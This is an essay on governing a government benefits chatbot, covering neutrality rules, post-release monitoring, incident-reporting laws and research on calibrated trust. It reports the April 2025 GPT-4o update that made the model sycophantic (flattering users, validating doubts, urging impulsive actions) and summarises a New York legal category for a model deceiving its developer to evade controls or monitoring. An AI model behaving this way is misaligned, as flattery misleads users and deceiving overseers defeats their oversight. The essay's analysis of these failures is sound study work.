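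The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that a March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, while the June draft required suppliers to ensure it outright. The final clause, in force since 19 October, drops most of this language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

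*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left officials some room to put political pressure on suppliers, but much less than the drafts had.

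A duty to disclose bias tests is easy to defend under any government because buyers of every party can read the results. The right to test for undefined "ideological content" is harder to justify, since suppliers can't prepare for it and a later administration could use the same words against opposite views. Publishing the test questions and grading rules after testing would largely resolve these objections.

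### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no rule could produce a truly neutral model. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. Even a commitment to hear all sides puts tolerance above other values. Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. People with political views write the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer by chance.

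But neutrality can be a matter of degree, as Fisher and colleagues accept, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost. If a claimant asked about cutting housing support, these would work roughly as follows:

| Technique | What the department would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Have the assistant decline to answer | Unhelpful, and biased if it refuses only one side |
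| Avoidance | Have it explain how housing support works instead | Can frustrate people or seem to endorse current policy |
| Reasonable pluralism | Have it set out all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Label any slant in the answer | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same answer | Ignores what a particular person wants to know |
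| Reflective neutrality | Match the claimant's own politics | Reinforces what people already believe |
| System transparency | Publish the assistant's known leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer several assistants with different leanings | Confusing when their answers conflict |

The argument is convincing against anyone who promises a perfectly neutral chatbot, but it is a much weaker reason to stop trying to be impartial. An answer that both sides approve of is better for public trust than one that only half the public accepts. The hardest problem in practice is deciding which views are reasonable enough to include. If the assistant treats a well-established fact as one opinion among several, it becomes less accurate without becoming fairer.

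The department could use different techniques for different questions. On facts such as the level of fraud, the assistant should give everyone the same answer with its source. If someone asks how to vote, it should decline, whichever party they mention. Questions about the merits of a policy are harder for a government service, because giving only the official reasons for a cut amounts to campaigning for the ministers who made it. The assistant should also give the main objections, in words the critics would accept, and the department should have people from several parties check them.

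## Watching systems after release

Suppose the department tested the benefits assistant on 300,000 invented conversations before launch. Claimants will have that many real ones in the first 11 days. Some will ask about situations that no tester thought of, and some harms are so rare that they will appear only after months of use. The supplier will also update the model and the government will change the benefit rates, so within a year the assistant may be quite different from the one that passed the tests.

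### From a complaint to a new test

A claimant calls the department because the AI assistant told her she had two months to appeal against a decision, when she had only one. The caseworker needs a way to record that the assistant gave the wrong deadline, or the department will file the call as an ordinary late appeal. The department can also look for errors itself by searching stored conversations and checking for claims where the final decision contradicts the assistant's advice.

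Someone then has to judge how urgent the problem is, which engineers call triage. The urgency depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is still happening. Staff could search for every conversation about appeals since the last update. If 400 claimants got the wrong deadline and 30 of them still have time to appeal, the department should call those 30 first.

The quickest way to stop the harm may be to switch off answers about appeals and send those questions to the telephone line. The supplier could also restore the previous version, provided it kept a copy and that version didn't have the same fault. If nobody knows the cause, or how many other answers are wrong, the department should withdraw the whole assistant. It needs to decide before launch who can order a withdrawal, including at weekends. The department should also write to people who have already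 missed the deadline and accept their late appeals.

The department should report the fault to the supplier, because other customers probably have it too, and to a regulator if the law requires it. Finally, testers can add the failed conversation to their tests, with variations in wording, but they also need to find out why they missed the fault. If their scenarios covered claims but not appeals, adding one question about appeals won't be enough.

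### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through these steps within a few days of releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

The cause was a change in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score is called a reward signal. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how fresher data and users' stored history were used. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main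 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

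Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded, which was how well the model pleased people. The benefits department could repeat the mistake with a satisfaction survey, since a claimant who is told she qualifies will probably rate the assistant highly whether or not the answer is right.

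The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored early use and feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users complained publicly that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

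OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the update had seriously harmed only one user in 100,000, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

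These are sensible changes, but the withdrawal was fast largely because millions of people could see the flattery in ordinary conversations. A wrong appeal deadline in one conversation in 50,000 would not have caused an outcry so quickly. The public also knows about the rejected warning only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. No regulator checked whether OpenAI's account was complete or whether the new tests worked.

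### Waymo and the school buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates carmakers in the United States and can investigate a defect and check whether a repair worked. In 2025 it investigated Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Drivers must normally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, since children may be crossing.

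NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drove the car on. As with GPT-4o, the harm came from combining parts that had each seemed acceptable separately.

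Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers later noticed that such cases had become more frequent, and they found the cause in October. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but had hit nobody.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought there had probably been other cases. At that mileage, the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.5 million miles. A hundred test cars each driving 15,000 miles a year would have received about one citation a year at that rate, so testers could easily have missed the fault before release.

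Waymo received a letter listing 19 violations in Texas and requesting that it stop operating at certain times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it would file its fix as a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall in December but refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo had already updated all 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall, but the filing put a dated account of the defect on the public record and gave the regulator a specific repair to check.

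The November fix may not have been enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The fix had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, so it couldn't prevent a human from giving the wrong answer.

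In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for its school bus violations had worked. Most of the violations the agency knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if later changes solved the problem, or if police issued fewer citations. Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

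A fault in a software release can endanger children at more stops than one careless driver can, because it can repeat in every car that has the release. Waymo could still fairly point out that people pass school buses too. Five other cars passed the bus in Austin that morning, and the company's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. Outside evidence also mattered. Cameras on Austin's school buses film passing cars, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo. The benefits assistant has no equivalent monitoring unless the department builds it.

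### What the law requires developers to report

New York, California and the European Union have each written duties to report AI incidents, in addition to their rules on safety frameworks and testing:

| Law | Who must report | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
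| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

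- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

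A catastrophic risk here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. California's list, as summarised by the National Law Review, is essentially the same.

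New York's 72-hour reporting period can start earlier than California's 15-day one. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so a developer there could spend weeks establishing what happened before the 15 days begin. First reports under New York's rule will often be incomplete or mistaken, but developers can amend them. An early, imperfect report is more useful than a later, more complete one when a model might still be deceiving its developer.

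The European definition of a serious incident is broader, covering death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system is linked to the harm, or is reasonably likely to be, and no later than the 15-day limit. This duty covers only high-risk systems. The main requirements for those systems begin in December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions.

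The GPT-4o update and the benefits assistant's wrong deadline would almost certainly not have counted as critical safety incidents in either American state, however many claimants the deadline affected. The deadline might not count in Europe either, unless the assistant had, for example, given worse advice to one ethnic group. The American laws also require very little reporting of near misses, since only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt.

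The public will learn little directly from these reports, because both states accept them confidentially and New York exempts them from its freedom of information law. California must publish its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's summaries begin a year later. The summaries will be anonymous and will combine incidents. This protects trade secrets and security but could make it impossible to tell which developer has a problem.

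### What incident databases can show

Researchers have built public databases of AI incidents without relying on developers' reports. The OECD runs one of the largest, which uses software to find and sort news stories. It counted 599 incidents and hazards in January 2026, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

The 599 incidents don't show how dangerous AI is, because nobody has counted how often AI is used. Aviation authorities, by contrast, can calculate accidents per million flights. If the monthly count of AI incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per use would have fallen by a third, but journalists would report twice as many incidents. The count also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, and it leaves out harms that never reach the news.

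Databases are much better for learning what can go wrong. Before launch, the department could search them for failures of other governments' chatbots and add those failures to its list of hazards. A single well-documented case is enough to add a failure to the list, however common or rare it is.

### How many harmful answers go unreported

The department knows how many conversations the assistant has, so it can calculate a rate of harm, but only from the harm it finds out about. If the assistant gives the permitted 100 seriously harmful answers a year and claimants report 5% of them, the department will receive about five reports. By chance, it would receive ten or more in about 3% of years even if the assistant were exactly at its limit, so it might reasonably treat ten reports as a warning.

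If the true rate doubled to 200 harmful answers, the department would expect ten reports. The chance of getting at least ten is then 54%, so it would miss the doubling almost half the time, after waiting a whole year. More reporting helps a great deal:

| Share of harmful answers reported | Reports expected at the limit | Reports that would stand out from chance | Chance of noticing that harm has doubled |
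|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 20% | 20 | 29 | 97% |

(A number stands out here if an assistant at its limit would reach it in fewer than one year in 20.)

The department can raise the share by putting a report button beside every answer and by having caseworkers ask late claimants where they got their information. But then a rise in reports no longer means a rise in harm. If a newspaper story made claimants twice as likely to complain, the department would expect ten reports even if the assistant hadn't changed.

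Looking for the harm directly is better. Suppose the assistant tells people they don't qualify in 2% of conversations, or 200,000 a year. The department could extract the facts from each of these and run them through the ordinary entitlement calculator. If the calculator gave a different answer in 1% of cases, staff would have 2,000 conversations to read, which at two minutes each is about 67 hours' work. This wouldn't catch cases where the assistant didn't ask about something important. For those, staff could phone a random sample of people who were told they didn't qualify and go through their circumstances again.

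### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation is the usual model for people who want more reporting of AI incidents. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend people for unintentional violations they report to NASA within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. This gives people a good reason to admit errors that nobody else noticed.

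The new American laws on AI keep developers' reports confidential, as aviation's reporting scheme does, but don't protect developers from penalties over what they report. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general. That is defensible for a catastrophe, which aviation's scheme wouldn't protect either, but it gives developers little reason to report a near miss voluntarily.

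The comparison with aviation also fails for reasons that no change in the law would remove. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes and has the training to explain what happened, but a claimant who gets a wrong answer about housing support from an AI system may never find out. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one flight remains useful, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Even in aviation, voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

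Caseworkers are the closest equivalent to pilots. They know the rules and see the assistant's mistakes when they decide claims, but they may keep quiet if they approved a bad assessment themselves. The department could let them report these mistakes to a team outside their own management, and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake. The scheme would be cheap to run and would reveal faults that claimants can't recognise.

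## Telling the public so that trust matches performance

Monitoring can give the benefits department an error rate for each kind of question. Publishing those rates helps claimants only if they then rely more on the assistant's good answers and less on its bad ones. Publishing them can also raise or lower trust in good and bad answers alike. An ordinary opinion poll can't distinguish these effects, because it records only how much people trust the system.

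### A measure of calibrated trust

People who take advice from AI can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, proposes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The same information gives a simple measure:

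calibrated trust = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose the benefits assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the department tries two ways of informing claimants:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 890 | 10 points |
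| Advertising campaign | 873 of 900 (97%) | 97 of 100 (97%) | 970 | 0 points |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 792 of 900 (88%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 832 | 48 points |

The campaign raises trust, but claimants still cannot tell good answers from bad. The marks make them much better at telling the difference, even though a poll would show that trust had fallen.

The measure's weakness is that it ignores how common wrong answers are. Someone who accepts every answer scores zero but makes the right choice 900 times in 1,000, while claimants who see the marks do so only 852 times. The marks are still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It probably does here, because a claimant who accepts a wrong answer could lose months of housing support, while one who rejects a right answer may only have to phone a caseworker.

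*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test counting only the errors people catch rewards them for suspecting everything. The department should therefore publish both acceptance rates and the difference between them.

A claimant may also accept an answer because she already believed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, which lets researchers count changes of mind. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can report high trust in a system that agrees with them without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

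### Citations, confidence marks and explanations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how the presentation of an answer affects trust. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group believed the answers were ordinary search results, and the others knew that AI had produced them. Some of those who knew also saw citations, coloured marks, ratings from other users or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the trust score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

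| Change in presentation | Effect on trust score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of an AI label | +0.043 |
| Citations added | +0.091 |
| One citation broken or irrelevant, instead of all valid | −0.021 (not significant) |
| Statements marked by how well web sources supported them | −0.157 |
| Only doubtful statements marked, instead of doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.338 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (not significant) |
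| Low helpfulness rating instead of a high one | −0.213 |

These effects are small. Citations raised trust by about 1.5% of the scale's six-point length. The preference for ordinary search is also doubtful. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, a difference that large appeared in about 27% of the shuffles.

The result for citations is more worrying. Participants who saw citations spent about six seconds longer on each question, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links. Each altered answer had only one bad link, so people might still notice if every source were invented. The helpfulness ratings also affected trust, although they were random numbers.

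Li and Aral conclude that marking the AI's certainty lowers trust whether that certainty is high or low. Their data support only part of this, because no group saw marks on well-supported statements alone. Some answers had both well-supported and doubtful statements marked, and others had only the doubtful ones marked. If participants saw these two versions about equally often, marking both kinds of statement changed trust by roughly −0.157 + 0.338/2, or almost nothing. Nearly all of the fall would then have come from the answers with only doubtful statements marked. Since the researchers had found conflicting evidence for those statements, some loss of trust was appropriate.

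Li and Aral measured trust scores, so their experiment can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They paid people with a high-school education in science to judge an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam problems. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
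|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues argue that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement. On this measure the full reasoning did just as well, though people who saw it accepted more wrong answers. If the same rates held for the assistant's 1,000 answers, claimants who saw the full reasoning would accept about 66 more right answers and seven more wrong ones than claimants who saw the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

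With only 25 people in each group, even the gap between 6.2 and 20.8 points could be due to chance. The department could reasonably try giving reasons for and against a refusal, but it should test this on its own claimants first.

### The cost of admitting to AI

Being open about using AI can also reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments that people and organisations who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread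 the work or that a human had checked it.

Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so hiding it is risky. Even so, more than half of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they avoided revealing when they used AI at work.

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in whoever used the AI, not trust in the AI system. Their results are relevant to a caseworker who drafts a letter with AI, but they don't show that claimants would trust the assistant's answers less after being told that it is AI. The law requires the department to tell them anyway.

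Later research has found the same penalty in some settings but not in others. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar results for news but effects in both directions for advertising. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed account of how a news article was made with AI lowered readers' trust, while a one-line notice did not. Readers still preferred the detailed version, or a notice they could expand. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosing AI involvement raised trust among machine learning experts who judged research summaries. Many of these experts saw disclosure as a professional duty, so they may have taken it as a sign of integrity.

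Disclosing only some uses of AI may be the worst choice. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) analysed reviews on the games shop Steam, which requires developers to disclose AI use. When developers disclosed AI-made sound but not the AI-made pictures that players could see, players gave them no credit for the disclosure. The reviewers chose to write, so they may have been angrier than most players.

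### Warnings, certificates and labels

A warning can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. In an experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a flattering chatbot with no label. Two of the labels warned about the flattery or its effects. They lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. The third label, which said only that the system was AI, had no detectable effect even on people's opinions of it.

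*The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice that carried various disclaimers, and average trust was 3.94 out of 5. People generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. A warning under every answer that the assistant "can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect claimants, partly because the warning is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Certificates have a mixed record too. Most people tell pollsters that assurance would make them more willing to trust AI, but experiments are less encouraging. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites studies in which seals on online shops raised trust, and others in which labels, including AI certification labels, had no effect. This may be because people don't know what the labels mean. The paper also describes a proposed "tipping point", above which a system is already trustworthy enough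 that a label adds nothing.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one word or the other. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of particular driving situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. That is a poor outcome for a safety label, because people credited the car with goodwill without gaining a better sense of when to rely on it.

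In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people's trust appeared to come mainly from a responsible authority behind the label and their own experience of the system. If the department displays its supplier's quality-management certificate, it should state who issued the certificate and that it doesn't cover the accuracy of the assistant's answers. Otherwise the certificate could raise trust in a bad assistant as much as in a good one.

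### Why people rely on wrong answers

Although people say they want assurance, many employees rely on AI output without checking it. Laziness may explain some of this, but checking is also hard for anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive without feedback, so the bad adviser's lead is probably due to chance.

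Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question they had been unsure about. The researchers had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, so a benefits assistant might mislead fewer people. But claimants usually get feedback weeks later, in a decision letter, if at all.

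People are more likely to overlook a missing step in AI reasoning than a contradiction or an invented fact. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people to judge AI reasoning that contained mistakes. When a step was missing, 35% to 42% of responses overlooked the error and still reported high trust or agreement, compared with 9% to 14% for contradictions and invented facts. An answer about housing support that leaves out the deadline has the same kind of error as a missing step.

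Telling people in advance about a system's limits seems to help only a little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to rate 15 predictions by a skin-cancer AI. Showing some of them example predictions beforehand made no consistent difference. Telling them that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction affected their ratings of individual cases, but not their overall trust in the system.

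The particular set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the advance information explained 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than instruction. But the AI performed differently on different sets, so the match would vary between sets even if everyone gave every prediction the same rating, which accounts for some of the gap. The figures for the trust ratings themselves were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

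The department could provide the missing feedback. When it decides a claim, it could send the claimant a short comparison of what the assistant told her and what the caseworker decided. This wouldn't reach people who didn't apply because the assistant gave them a wrong answer.

### Whether to aim at trust

Gillespie and colleagues make the usual argument for trying to raise trust, that people won't keep accepting and using AI without it and society would lose much of the benefit. This argument has some force for the benefits assistant. If claimants rejected 40% of its correct answers about pensions, some would miss money they are legally owed. Improving an assistant that already works won't necessarily fix such unwarranted distrust.

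The experiments add a practical reason to O'Neill's objection to "more trust" as an aim. Li and Aral found that a broken link raised trust about as much as a working one, and that a made-up high helpfulness rating also raised it. These methods are far easier than halving an error rate. An official judged by a trust score would be tempted to use them, and the score would rise whether or not the assistant improved.

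Calibrated trust avoids that problem, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply the idea too widely. It assumes that somebody knows which answers are right and that the user's goals are fixed. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a hiker who asks an AI which path to take in fog. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and she slips in a storm and injures her head. Her trust in the recommendation was justified, yet she might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or to ask an experienced hiker.

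A claimant who asks whether to move in with her partner is in a similar position. The assistant can correctly calculate how much housing support she would lose, but there is no right answer to check against on whether she should move. Benk and Sokol would have the AI help her work out her goals and options, though they admit that decisions are hard to judge except by their outcomes. Their criticism doesn't apply to the calculation or to most questions about entitlement, because these have right answers.

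The department should set targets for the assistant's accuracy, for how often people accept its correct answers, and for how often they accept its wrong ones, but not for overall trust. If people reject too many correct answers on one subject, a campaign about that subject is justified as long as it uses true evidence and doesn't also lead them to accept more wrong answers.

### What to publish

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between pensions and housing support. The department could publish a short table every quarter, based on graded answers and on tests in which volunteers decide whether to follow them:

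| | Pensions | Housing support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the latest test | 50 of 5,000 (1 in 100) | 1,000 of 5,000 (1 in 5) |
| Right answers that people accepted | 92% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 85% | 84% |
| Calibrated trust | 7 points | 7 points |
| What claimants should do | Check the deadline in the official letter | Ask a caseworker before acting |

In this example, people rely on the assistant equally for both subjects, although it is wrong 20 times as often about housing. Since warnings have so little effect on behaviour, the department should stop the assistant from answering housing questions until the supplier has fixed it, and use the table to explain the decision to the public.

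Beside the table, the department should publish the date, the version of the assistant, what counted as a wrong answer, who checked the results and the margin of error. It should also list serious failures and what it did for the people affected. Journalists and auditors will want the full test method and anonymised examples. Publishing bad results promptly is also safer for the department's reputation if having others expose them reduces trust more than disclosing them itself, as happened in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

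Most claimants will never open that page, so the conversation itself has to include the information they need. One line can identify the assistant as AI and link to the details. Each answer about entitlement should cite the official rule. Software should check that the link works and that the rule supports the answer, because readers probably won't check. The assistant should flag only statements that are in doubt, with a button to reach a caseworker.

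The department should test the wording before using it. It could give volunteers invented cases, show the new notice to a random half, and compare how many right and wrong answers each half accepts. If each person judged one wrong answer, the test would need about 290 people in each half to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who accept it. Asking people whether they found the notice reassuring would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether the notice stopped anyone from following bad advice.
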